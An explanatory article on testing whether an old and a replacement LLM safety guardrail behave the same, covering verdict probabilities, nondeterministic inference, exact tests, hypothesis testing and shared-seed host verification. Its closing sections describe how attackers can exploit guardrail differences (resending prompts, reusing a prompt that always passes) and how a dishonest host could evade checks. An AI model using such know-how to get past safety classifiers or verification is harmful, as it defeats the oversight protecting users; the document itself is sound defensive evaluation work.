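# Testing whether two probabilistic LLM guardrails are equivalent in distribution

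## How a learned guardrail decides and why its verdict can vary

A guardrail is a component that allows or blocks text on its way into or out of a language model. A company might use one guardrail to stop its chatbot from receiving requests for help with a crime, and another to check the chatbot's replies. A guardrail's verdict is its decision on one input in one run, coded as 1 for block and 0 for allow.

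Teams eventually replace their guardrails. They may switch to a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware, adopt a vendor's new version, or move the same model to another provider's servers. The security company Sangfor put a guardrail into production on 30 March 2026, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows it through six further versions, one for each of six threats that the company picked from those the guardrail was missing. Each new version should catch its new threat, but someone has to check whether it still does the rest of the old version's job. Vendors' descriptions don't settle this. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, for example, calls Llama Guard 4 a drop-in replacement for two versions of Llama Guard 3, which could mean that it works with the same software, gives the same verdicts, or both.

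Checking whether two copies of a rule-based filter are equivalent is simple in principle. A filter that blocks any text containing one of 500 phrases always gives the same verdict on the same input, so the team can run both copies on the same inputs and compare the outputs byte for byte. A single mismatch proves that the copies differ. This test doesn't work for a learned guardrail, whose decision comes from a trained model, because the original may give different verdicts on the same input. A mismatch between the old and new guardrails could then reflect a real change or only normal variation between runs.

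### From prompt to verdict

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, sort learned guardrails into filtering services sold by model providers, small text classifiers, and large language models that act as judges. They describe the first two with the same rule, which computes a risk score, passes the text if the score is no higher than a threshold, and otherwise withholds it. The language-model judge in their scheme returns only "accept" or "reject", but that verdict usually comes from an underlying score too.

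Suppose Llama Guard 4 is checking a user's question about how to pick the lock on a garden shed. Software first pastes the question into a template. Meta's template states the task, lists fourteen categories of unsafe content, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, includes the conversation, and ends with an instruction that the first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". The model then judges the question by predicting the next word.

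The model reads the whole template and computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Only two of them matter here. Write *u* for the logit of "unsafe" and *s* for the logit of "safe". The usual conversion from logits to probabilities, restricted to these two words, gives the score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-s)}}$$

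So the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If *u* is 2.0 and *s* is 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.60. The guardrail then blocks the shed question if the threshold is 0.5 but allows it if the threshold is 0.7. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes this procedure for the earlier model, using the first token's probability as the "unsafe" score and applying a threshold to it. IBM's sample code for its Granite Guardian models uses the tokens "yes" (risky) and "no" (safe) instead.

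The verdict probability p_A(x) is the chance that guardrail A blocks input *x* in a fresh run, and it can differ from the score. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 and perfectly repeatable arithmetic, the shed question scores 0.60 and is blocked every time, so its verdict probability is 1. If the software instead has no threshold and lets the model produce the word by random draw, the verdict probability depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At temperature 1 the model produces "unsafe" in 60% of runs, and at temperature 0.5 it does so in 69%. As the temperature falls to zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. The same logits can therefore give a verdict probability of 0.60, 0.69 or 1, depending on how the surrounding software uses them. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026)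 point out in *CorrectGuard* that commercial guardrails often return only the decision. In that case, the only way to estimate p_A(x) is to send *x* repeatedly and count how often it is blocked.

Other guardrails that can answer without reasoning first include Qwen3Guard, which Faulkner and colleagues tested, and NemotronGuard, which *TRACE* (2026) lists among the models of 2025. Newer ones tend to offer reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy along with the text, generate a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning), and then give a decision; a developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Several models can run with or without reasoning, including those described in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*. The guardrail in *AdaGuard* (2026)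 sets its own amount of reasoning for each input, which adds another step at which the path to a verdict can vary.

With a reasoning guardrail the verdict probability becomes an average. If *c* stands for a chain of thought, then

$$p_A(x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{block} \mid x, c)$$

The verdict probability is the average chance of a block across every chain the model might generate for this input, weighted by how likely each chain is. Suppose that seven chains in ten treat the shed question as a burglary and end in a block, while three in ten settle on a locked-out owner and end in an allow. The verdict probability is then 0.7, although any single run either blocks the question or allows it.

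In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how close to 0 or 1 a guardrail's scores are in single runs. They read the score from the logits of the two label words, once without reasoning and once after a completed chain. Without reasoning, a fine-tuned safety classifier gave many moderate scores, between 0.3 and 0.7. After reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that were wrong. They also stopped one chain after each token and asked for the verdict there. The input was harmless, but the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. So a score of 0.99 from a reasoning guardrail describes the verdict after one chain and gives little information about the verdict after the next.

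Two independent reasoning chains on the same input usually lead to the same verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that they agreed for 97.5% of text inputs, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that reasoning changed the model's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. But guardrails with the same average rate of disagreement can behave quite differently. The rate is 2.5% if one prompt in twenty has an even chance of either verdict and the rest never vary, but also if every prompt has about a 1.3% chance of getting its less common verdict. Only repeats, meaning further independent runs on the same prompt, can distinguish these cases.

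### Why two runs can disagree

Random sampling is the obvious cause, but setting the temperature to zero to remove it isn't always possible. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one provider's service. The task was to label medical-device documents as satisfying a requirement or not, which isn't a guardrail's job but also calls for a yes-or-no verdict on a text. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero. Four more accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

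Even where greedy decoding is available, it doesn't guarantee the same output twice, because the result of a computer's addition can depend on the order of the numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying output to changes in batch size. Servers process many users' requests together, and the graphics chip's routines choose their order of addition according to how many requests are in the batch. A user can't control who else is sending requests at that moment, so the last digits of the logits vary with server load. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, since running a model twice on exactly the same batch gives exactly the same bits.

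A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all 62 the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close.

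For a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to scores between about 0.49 and 0.51. That range is narrow, but those runs used float16. In bfloat16, a coarser format, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured disturbances eight times as large, 99.9% of them within 0.375. If a guardrail's logits shift by up to 0.375, its verdict could change for scores between about 0.41 and 0.59. The shed question, at 0.60, is just outside this range. If a team sets its threshold at 0.7, the range moves to around 0.7.

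A longer answer has more chances for a near-tie between tokens, and one changed token may change everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 the other. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) re-ran 700 byte-identical prompts under greedy decoding and found that 6.3% of the responses differed. That figure is for a chatbot's full responses, so it doesn't carry over to guardrail verdicts. A guardrail that answers with one word has this risk at one token, while a reasoning guardrail has it at every token of its reasoning.

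Many of these changes to the text don't affect the decision, but some do. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to his own server from eight senders at once, with and without routines that keep the arithmetic independent of the batch. Nothing varied with the routines, but without them the full output varied on 58 prompts and the label varied on 5.

These effects are easy to miss in a quick trial. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same greedy output when run alone, among 32 copies, among 128 copies and among 128 mixed requests, but a different output among 8 copies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect at one sequence length for the three batch sizes they tested, but affected more than half of the token choices at half that length. An engineer who sends test prompts one at a time on a quiet server may well see perfect repeatability and conclude that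 the production system has it too.

A model's host can also change how the model runs without telling anyone. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on two days and, within each day, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs. Between the two days, the label changed on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other, although the model name stayed the same. Nobody outside Google can say why. The service used to reach a model may matter too. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 of 70 through Amazon's. Hardware alone could produce such differences, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics chips alter greedy outputs.

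So p_A(x) describes a guardrail as served, with a particular template, threshold, number format, chip, load and date, and the model's name alone doesn't determine it.

### One prompt as a coin

Statistically, a guardrail's verdict on a prompt can be treated as a coin toss in which heads means block. The probability of heads is almost zero for a plainly harmless prompt, but it may be close to one half for the shed question.

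Suppose long records show that the old guardrail, A, blocks the shed question half the time, so p_A(x) is 0.5. The team runs the replacement, B, on the same question 20 times. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the team keeps unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. Here, it is that B blocks the question with the same probability as A. If so, B should block about 10 times, though 8 or 13 would not be surprising. The team therefore decides beforehand which counts would lead it to reject the null hypothesis, such as 15 or more, or 5 or fewer. If B's blocking probability is also 0.5, such a count occurs in 4.1% of experiments, and in each of these the team would wrongly conclude that B differs from A. The highest rate of such false alarms that the team will tolerate is the significance level, by convention 5%.

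A p-value is the chance of a count at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 14 blocks in 20 it is 0.115, too high to reject that hypothesis. Suzuki compared two routes to Claude Haiku 4.5. The label varied on 4 prompts through one route and on none through the other, which gives a p-value of 0.125, again too high to reject the null hypothesis. The full output varied on 31 prompts through one route and 2 through the other, which gives a p-value below one in a million, low enough to reject it.

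Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists. Suppose that B blocks the shed question 70% of the time, a large change. A test of 20 runs would reach the count of 15 blocks only 42% of the time, so the team would miss the change more often than not. With 100 runs and the same 5% level, the power rises to about 98%.

A confidence interval is a range of values consistent with the data. The method used to calculate a 95% interval gives a range containing the true value in at least 95% of experiments. For 14 blocks in 20, the interval is 46% to 88%. It includes 50%, so the team can't say that B has changed, but it also includes 85%, so they can't say that B has stayed the same.

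Deployments whose label never varied on any of the 70 prompts could still vary on others. For these deployments, Suzuki gives a 95% upper limit of 4.2%, or about one in 24, on the share of prompts whose label would vary in such a test.

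## What exact tests show for rule-based guardrails

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) compared Python and TypeScript implementations of a rule-based guardrail in Bee, an AI system from the Singapore company HEOSSI. Both implementations matched the verdicts of a simple reference program in all 101,653 cases that used HEOSSI's production rules. HEOSSI keeps those rules private, so Frost also published a stand-in set, which gave no mismatches in 100,345 cases. Results like these establish byte-level parity, which means that two implementations return identical bytes on every tested input.

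### One filter in two languages

The filter checks a chatbot's answer while it is still appearing on the user's screen. The text arrives in chunks, and the filter has to release or withhold each chunk before the next one arrives. Its policy has four families of rules, each with two text patterns. The filter blocks as soon as the text so far contains both patterns from any one family.

The reference program searches the whole answer again whenever a chunk arrives. For an answer of 16,384 characters in chunks of eight, these repeated searches took 770 milliseconds with Python's standard engine. Frost's replacement, which reads each character once and keeps a record of partial matches, took 38 milliseconds. With chunks of 512 characters, the repeated searches were faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29. A faster filter is a safe replacement only if its verdicts stay the same, and it is easy to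 get them wrong.

Frost gives the example of a family that requires the whole words "color" and "printer". If a chunk ends with "color", the first pattern matches because the end of the text so far counts as the end of a word. If the next chunk begins with "s", the text now reads "colors" and the pattern no longer matches. A replacement that kept the first match would block the answer when "printer" appeared later. The reference program would search the text again, find no whole word "color", and let the answer through. Frost's replacement avoids this error by separating matches that depend on the temporary end of the text from matches that no later character can undo.

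A bug like this shows up only when the text splits in the wrong place, so Frost split 37 texts with known matches at every character, which gave 1,653 cases. The other 100,000 production cases came from a random generator designed to produce text close to what the rules match, including correct matches, one-character changes, altered capitals, moved line breaks and characters outside the basic English set. A single mismatch, crash, timeout or match to the wrong family would have failed the whole run.

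Test cases can't cover every text, so Frost also proved that the replacement method withholds the same first chunk as the reference for every text, every way of splitting it and every policy in the permitted pattern language. The proof is by induction on the characters. The replacement keeps a record of the partial matches still in progress, the last character and any permanent match. This record is correct for an empty text. If it is correct after some stretch of text, the next character updates it exactly as a fresh search would, so it stays correct. Chunks only group the characters, so they can't change the result.

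The theorem covers only the method, though. A typing error in the TypeScript code would break the filter without invalidating the proof, so the finite tests are still needed. The proof also applies only to the current pattern language, and Frost notes that any extension would require a new proof and new tests. Nobody outside HEOSSI had repeated the tests when Frost published them.

Neither the theorem nor the tests measure how much harm the filter catches. In the original version of the study, Frost ran a four-family scanner on 394 chatbot responses that a jury of language models had labeled unsafe, and it flagged none of them. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small learned guardrail, flagged 202. Two perfect copies of the scanner would agree on all 394 responses while missing every one. They would also share the scanner's false alarms. Among 13,114 of the company's own training answers, it flagged four,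 all of which discussed how to defend against cyberattacks.

### From zero mismatches to a bound

How large could the mismatch rate be if a test finds no mismatches? Let *p* be the chance of a mismatch on one random case. The chance that *n* independent cases all match is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

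The 3 in this formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect, but warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. Suzuki's limit of 4.2% for 70 prompts whose label never varied is close to the 4.3% that the rule gives (3/70).

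With 100,000 random cases, the limit is 0.003%. A service that sends a million answers a day could still have 30 mismatches a day at that rate.

Even this figure is somewhat optimistic, because Frost's 100,000 cases come from only 10,000 generated texts, each split in ten ways. A text that triggers a bug under one split may well trigger it under others, so the ten cases aren't independent. Counting texts instead of cases gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the share of texts with a mismatch in such a test. The 1,653 hand-picked cases don't count toward *n* because they weren't drawn at random.

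The bigger restriction is that the random cases all come from Frost's generator. If real answers contain something the generator never produces, and it triggers a bug, even a billion clean cases would put no limit on how often that bug occurs. For the rule-based filter, the theorem covers much of this gap because it holds for every text. There is no comparable theorem for two language models with different weights, so any limit on their mismatch rate depends on where the test prompts came from.

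### Four levels of equality

For rule-based filters, "the same" has an obvious meaning, because there is little to compare beyond the verdict and the released text. A learned guardrail also produces a score and often a chain of thought, so "the same" can mean more than one thing. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (Stepanov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes four levels of equality for software that updates a statistical analysis as data arrive, and these levels also suit guardrails well.

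Bitwise equality requires every digit to match, and is expected only when the same implementation performs the same operations in the same order on the same platform. Tolerance equality allows numbers to differ by up to a declared amount, as they may between two programming languages or two kinds of chip. Decision equality requires the same discrete outputs, which for a guardrail are its verdicts. Distributional equality requires the same probabilities but allows single runs to differ, and it applies to procedures that use random numbers from different generators.

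Two guardrails can give a prompt nearly equal scores and still reach different verdicts. Suppose guardrail A gives a prompt a score of 0.4999999 and guardrail B gives it 0.5000001. The scores differ by two ten-millionths, which is within almost any tolerance, but with a threshold of 0.5, A allows the prompt and B blocks it. Stepanov and Novikov point out that even agreement to twelve decimal places can't rule this out, because the verdict changes abruptly at the threshold while the score varies continuously. Scores that are far apart can also lead to the same verdict. For example, 0.55 and 0.95 both lead to a block.

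Their remedy is to report each score's distance from the threshold and flag any decision whose score falls within the tolerance. A team can then separate a mismatch between 0.4999999 and 0.5000001, which gives almost no information about the replacement, from one between 0.2 and 0.9. This requires access to scores, which commercial guardrails often don't provide.

Bitwise equality can also fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. Python's built-in `sum` function began correcting for rounding errors in version 3.12. Stepanov and Novikov found that the same program, which used `sum`, gave results with different last digits under different versions of Python.

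### Why a stored answer fails

They found the problem because they keep a file of sixteen test cases with the inputs and every expected output. Engineers commonly use such files to test a new version of a program, comparing its outputs with the file and investigating any difference. This method works only if an unchanged program always passes.

An unchanged learned guardrail can fail the check because its verdicts can vary between runs. If the file records "block" for the question about picking the lock on a garden shed, and the guardrail blocks this question half the time, it fails the check at least half the time. Failure becomes more likely as the file gets longer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that two runs of reasoning guardrails agreed on 97.5% of prompts. At that rate, an unchanged guardrail has at most an 8% chance of matching 100 stored verdicts (0.975¹⁰⁰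 ≈ 0.08).

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, ran into this with a different kind of classifier. Their system records a language model's answers and tries to replace the model with an ordinary program, which by default must reproduce every recorded answer byte for byte. When the task was to assign a priority to incoming messages, the model was 92.5% repeatable. The exact check failed because the recordings contained conflicting answers for three inputs, which no program could have reproduced. The model was perfectly repeatable at sorting support tickets, in 80 recordings. Stored answers can therefore work for an easy classification task, but a team has to measure repeatability before relying on them.

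A changed guardrail can also pass. If the replacement always blocks the shed question, it matches the stored "block" every time, while the original matches it only half the time. Dropping the uncertain prompts from the file would stop the false failures, but it would leave only prompts that are plainly harmless or harmful. A replacement could get all of those right and still treat borderline requests differently from the original.

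### Removing the randomness

One objection is that engineers could remove the variation between runs and go back to exact tests.

Language model servers can largely be made to give repeatable outputs at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation to changing batch sizes and wrote kernels (routines that run on a graphics chip) that remove it. These batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in a fixed order, regardless of what other requests the server is handling. In a typical language model, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones) need such kernels, because only these operations add up long lists of numbers.

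Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. To keep all its cores busy, a chip may split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but the number of parts depends on the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part at, say, 256 tokens, so it always adds three full parts and one of 232, and the rounding stays the same. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the question about Richard Feynman were identical.

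Batch invariance slowed inference. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request that required a repeatable answer joined ten that didn't, the server's output fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

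Newer methods reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard fast kernels but controls the shape of the batches they receive, and produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the surrounding software picks a kernel according to the load, and two kernels may round the same sum differently. Under standard settings, a change in load alone altered a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, the two serving programs they tested. These figures come from models that write fairly long answers, and the slowdown may differ for a guardrail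 that reads a long prompt and writes one word. Even so, speed no longer looks like a strong reason to give up on repeatability.

vLLM and SGLang may not deliver complete repeatability, even in their deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the models on which its developers have tested it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both deterministic modes by changing how the server handled a request and comparing every bit of the logits. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of four setups matched in every test. The fourth matched when the batch changed, but its logits matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text token by token and reading the same text in one pass. On Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had mismatches in every kind of test.

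Tests that compare reused computations with fresh ones matter particularly for guardrails, because every request starts with the same long template and a server has good reason to compute it once and reuse the result. For Gemma, reused and fresh computations gave identical logits in only 9 to 13 of 14 comparisons, depending on the setup. Qin and colleagues caution that such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, and most of them probably wouldn't change a verdict. Their system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used automated proof tools to verify its design.

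If a team uses a system like this with greedy decoding, each prompt has a verdict probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the team can compare two copies of the *same* guardrail as Frost compared two copies of a filter. This is useful after a restart, or to confirm that a second identical server has the right files. Vosti's guarantee, like Detent's, holds for one set of weights and one fixed deployment. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that a different chip or software version may give a different but repeatable result.

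Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, makes outputs repeatable at temperatures above zero too. Both vLLM and SGLang accept a seed with each request. But if the shed question has a score of 0.60 and the guardrail draws its verdict at random, a fixed seed only repeats one draw. The guardrail still blocks the question for 60% of seeds, so users who get a new seed with each request will see both verdicts, even though a test with one seed shows only one.

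### Checking a provider with a shared seed

Seeds are more useful for checking whether a company that hosts a model is running it as advertised, which is how *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses them. The host and the checker agree on a seed. At each step, the kind of sampling software the paper covers generates a random number for every possible token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The checker gets the same random numbers from the same seed, so it can pick a different token only if its logits differ from the host's.

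In the earlier shed question, the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.6 for "safe", at temperature 1. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the expected answer is "safe". A host whose logits differ by a few hundredths because of rounding will also get "safe". But a host running a compressed copy, with logits of 2.3 and 1.4, gets totals of 2.4 and 2.3 and answers "unsafe". The checker then records a gap of 0.4, which is its own total for the expected word minus its own total for the host's word. When the words match, the gap is zero.

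With honest hosts, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps over many tokens and compared the result with the range that honest setups produce. This separated models compressed to 4 bits per weight from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the stored intermediate results typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method needs that many tokens because a slightly misconfigured model often produced the expected token more than 95% of the time, so any short answer from it would probably pass an exact check. Even with a shared seed, the evidence therefore comes from comparing a statistic over many outputs with a threshold for normal deviation. A one-word guardrail produces one token per verdict, and that token would rarely change on clearly harmless prompts, so a check based on verdicts alone could need far more prompts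 than these token counts suggest.

The normal range also depends partly on what the user chooses to accept. For one model, a different but legitimate software implementation deviated about as much as compressing intermediate results did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether that is noise or a fault. When they pooled results from several kinds of hardware for the same model, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

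DiFR requires the model's weights, the host's sampling procedure and, above temperature zero, the seed. It therefore can't be used on commercial guardrails whose vendors keep the weights private. Testing only at temperature zero avoids the need for a seed, but a dishonest host could run the correct model for those requests and a different one for the rest. DiFR tests whether a host is running a particular model. A team that has deliberately switched models needs to know whether the new one behaves like the old one, which DiFR doesn't test.

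A shared seed can still help with that if the team runs both guardrails itself. Suppose A blocks the shed question with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.7, each by a random draw between the same two words. Independent runs give different verdicts 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). Using the same random number for each word removes the disagreement that comes from luck, so they differ only 10% of the time, which is the difference between their probabilities. With a reasoning guardrail, the benefit fades once the two chains of thought diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to different sentences.

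Fixing seeds and kernels can't remove the 10%, because two guardrails with different weights compute different logits, as do two copies of one guardrail at different precisions. Some verdicts will differ however repeatable each guardrail is. If both are perfectly repeatable, every mismatch is a real difference on that prompt. A team that finds 130 mismatches in 10,000 prompts then knows that the guardrails aren't identical, which it could have guessed before the test. It still has to decide whether 130 is too many, and estimate how often the guardrails will disagree on the prompts its users send next month.

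## What agreement in distribution can mean

A team whose old and new guardrails have different weights can't expect their outputs to match byte for byte, so it will usually make the weaker claim that the two behave the same statistically. That claim can mean at least four different things. Guardrails that satisfy the weakest version can still differ in ways that matter a great deal to anyone trying to get past them.

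Suppose a team has 1,000 attack prompts that a guardrail should block. Guardrail A blocks each prompt with probability 0.9, independently in each run. Guardrail B always blocks the same 900 prompts and never blocks the other 100. No real guardrail is as uniform as A, but assuming this keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the two guardrails have equal block rates. This depends on the prompt distribution, π, which specifies the prompts that can arrive and how often each one does. In the example, π gives each of the 1,000 prompts the same chance. If *X* is a prompt drawn from π, the claim is that the average verdict probabilities are equal:

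$$E[p_A(X)] = E[p_B(X)]$$

A and B satisfy it, since both block 90% of attacks.

A stronger claim is that the guardrails have equal histograms. The team works out p_A(x) for every prompt, draws a histogram of the results, does the same for B, and finds the same picture. Formally, for every value *t* between 0 and 1,

$$P(p_A(X) \le t) = P(p_B(X) \le t)$$

A and B fail this. A's histogram has a single bar at 0.9, while B's has a tall bar at 1 and a short one at 0.

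Two guardrails can have identical histograms and still treat the same prompts differently. Suppose a third guardrail, C, also blocks 900 prompts every time and misses 100 every time, but B's 100 are about fraud and C's 100 are about weapons. B and C then have identical histograms but give opposite verdicts on 200 of the 1,000 prompts.

Per-prompt equality rules this out. It requires the per-prompt difference, D(x) = p_A(x) − p_B(x), to be zero on almost every prompt, which means that any exceptions have a total probability of zero under π:

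$$P(p_A(X) = p_B(X)) = 1$$

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this strict sense of agreement in distribution to check whether a company is serving the language model it advertises. Its null hypothesis is π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x), where π(x) is the probability of drawing prompt *x* for the test, P(y|x) is the probability that the genuine model answers *x* with text *y*, and Q(y|x) is the same probability for the company's service. If π(x) is zero, both sides are zero, so the hypothesis places no restriction on how the models answer that prompt. In most of the paper's simulations, π covered 25 short passages from Wikipedia, so equality would apply only to those 25 prompts.

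The strongest claim is run-by-run equality, which means that two guardrails give the same verdict on every prompt whenever all the random numbers used in the run, *u*, are the same for both. Frost's theorem about the rule-based filter is a claim of this kind, though it involves no random numbers. The theorem covers every text, so it needs no prompt distribution.

Each claim implies the weaker ones. If two guardrails give the same verdict on every prompt for every *u*, they block each prompt equally often as *u* varies, so their verdict probabilities are equal on every prompt. Their histograms are therefore equal, and so are the averages of those histograms, which are the block rates.

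None of these implications works in reverse. A and B have equal block rates without equal histograms, and B and C have equal histograms without per-prompt equality. Two guardrails can also have equal verdict probabilities on a prompt but give different verdicts when they share the same randomness. For example, suppose each draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. One blocks the question about picking a shed lock if its number is below 0.5, and the other blocks it if its number is 0.5 or higher. Both have a verdict probability of 0.5, but they always disagree if they use the same number.

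Something similar could happen by accident if one guardrail answers "unsafe" and another answers "yes", because the same seed may assign different random numbers to the two words that mean "block". In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) run different language models on the same random numbers and assume that the models share a vocabulary.

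Drug regulators face a similar choice when they compare two versions of a medicine, and distinguish average, population and individual bioequivalence.

### When the prompts change

Next month's attacks won't have the same mix as the team's 1,000. If half of them come from the 100 prompts that B misses, A will still block 90% of attacks, but B will block only 50%. Block rates can also diverge between guardrails with equal histograms. If attackers switch from fraud to weapons, C's block rate will fall while B's rises.

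Per-prompt equality carries over to a new mix of prompts if every prompt in it could have come from the old one, because changing how often a prompt arrives can't create a difference on that prompt. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) compare two populations that may have different mixes of inputs. They assume that any set of inputs with zero probability in one population also has zero probability in the other, so it makes no difference which mix the definition uses.

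That assumption is demanding for a guardrail, because attackers write prompts that nobody has tested, and per-prompt equality on the old prompts does not imply equality on those. Per-prompt equality also has to be exact to carry over in full. Suppose two guardrails agree perfectly on 999 of the 1,000 prompts and always disagree on the last. Under π, the difference affects one prompt in a thousand, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time.

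### How often single runs disagree

A team could skip verdict probabilities and simply count disagreements. It would run both guardrails once on each prompt and report the discordance, which is the share of prompts with different verdicts. Two independent runs on a prompt differ if A blocks and B allows, or if B blocks and A allows. The chance of this is

$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

Replacing B with a second run of A gives A's self-disagreement, 2p_A(1 − p_A). This is zero for a prompt that A always blocks or always allows, and it peaks at 50% when p_A is 0.5.

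Comparing these two figures can be misleading. The replacement seems to add no variation if it disagrees with the old guardrail no more often than the old guardrail disagrees with itself.

In the example, A's self-disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A differs from B in 10% of runs on the 900 prompts that B blocks and in 90% of runs on the 100 that B allows. The discordance is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which equals A's self-disagreement of 18%, so B passes the check.

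B would be very different to attack, though. Suppose an attacker sends the same prompt five times and needs only one attempt to get through. The chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, against A, but 10% on average against B, where repetition doesn't help because 100 of the prompts always get through and the other 900 never do. After 20 attempts, the chance is 88% against A and still 10% against B. However, an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past B can reuse it indefinitely, while a prompt that has just got past A has only a one-in-ten chance of doing so again. The chance of success is the same against both, 41% in five tries, only if the attacker sends a new random prompt each time.

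The check fails here because it amounts to comparing block rates. A blocks every prompt with probability 0.9, so its discordance with another guardrail is 0.9(1 − *b*) + 0.1*b*, which depends only on the other guardrail's block rate, *b*. The check can also fail on individual prompts. If A blocks the shed question half the time, the discordance on that question is 50% whatever the replacement does. If A blocks it 60% of the time, a replacement that always blocks it will disagree with A in 40% of runs, which is less than the 48% of runs in which A disagrees with itself.

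The team left out B's self-disagreement, which is zero. Write s_A for A's self-disagreement on a prompt and s_B for B's. Expanding the formulas shows that

$$\text{discordance} = \tfrac{1}{2}s_A + \tfrac{1}{2}s_B + D^2$$

Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the three terms for A and B are 9%, 0% and 9%. For A and a perfect copy of A, they are 9%, 9% and 0%. Both sums are 18%, but half of the total for A and B comes from real differences between the guardrails. Gao and colleagues use a distance with the same structure. It adds the rates at which outputs match within each model's sample and subtracts twice the rate at which they match between samples. For verdicts, this distance equals 2D², which a team can estimate if it has repeats.

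More prompts can't replace the repeats. With one run of each guardrail per prompt, the team sees only how often each pair of verdicts occurs:

| Verdicts | A and B | A and a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both block | 81% | 81% |
| Only A blocks | 9% | 9% |
| Only the other blocks | 9% | 9% |
| Both allow | 1% | 1% |

The columns are identical, so even a million prompts like these would not distinguish B from a copy of A. The team would have to run B again on the same prompts, or know something about which prompts should be treated alike. If it knew that B's 100 misses were all questions about fraud, for example, it could look at the fraud questions separately.

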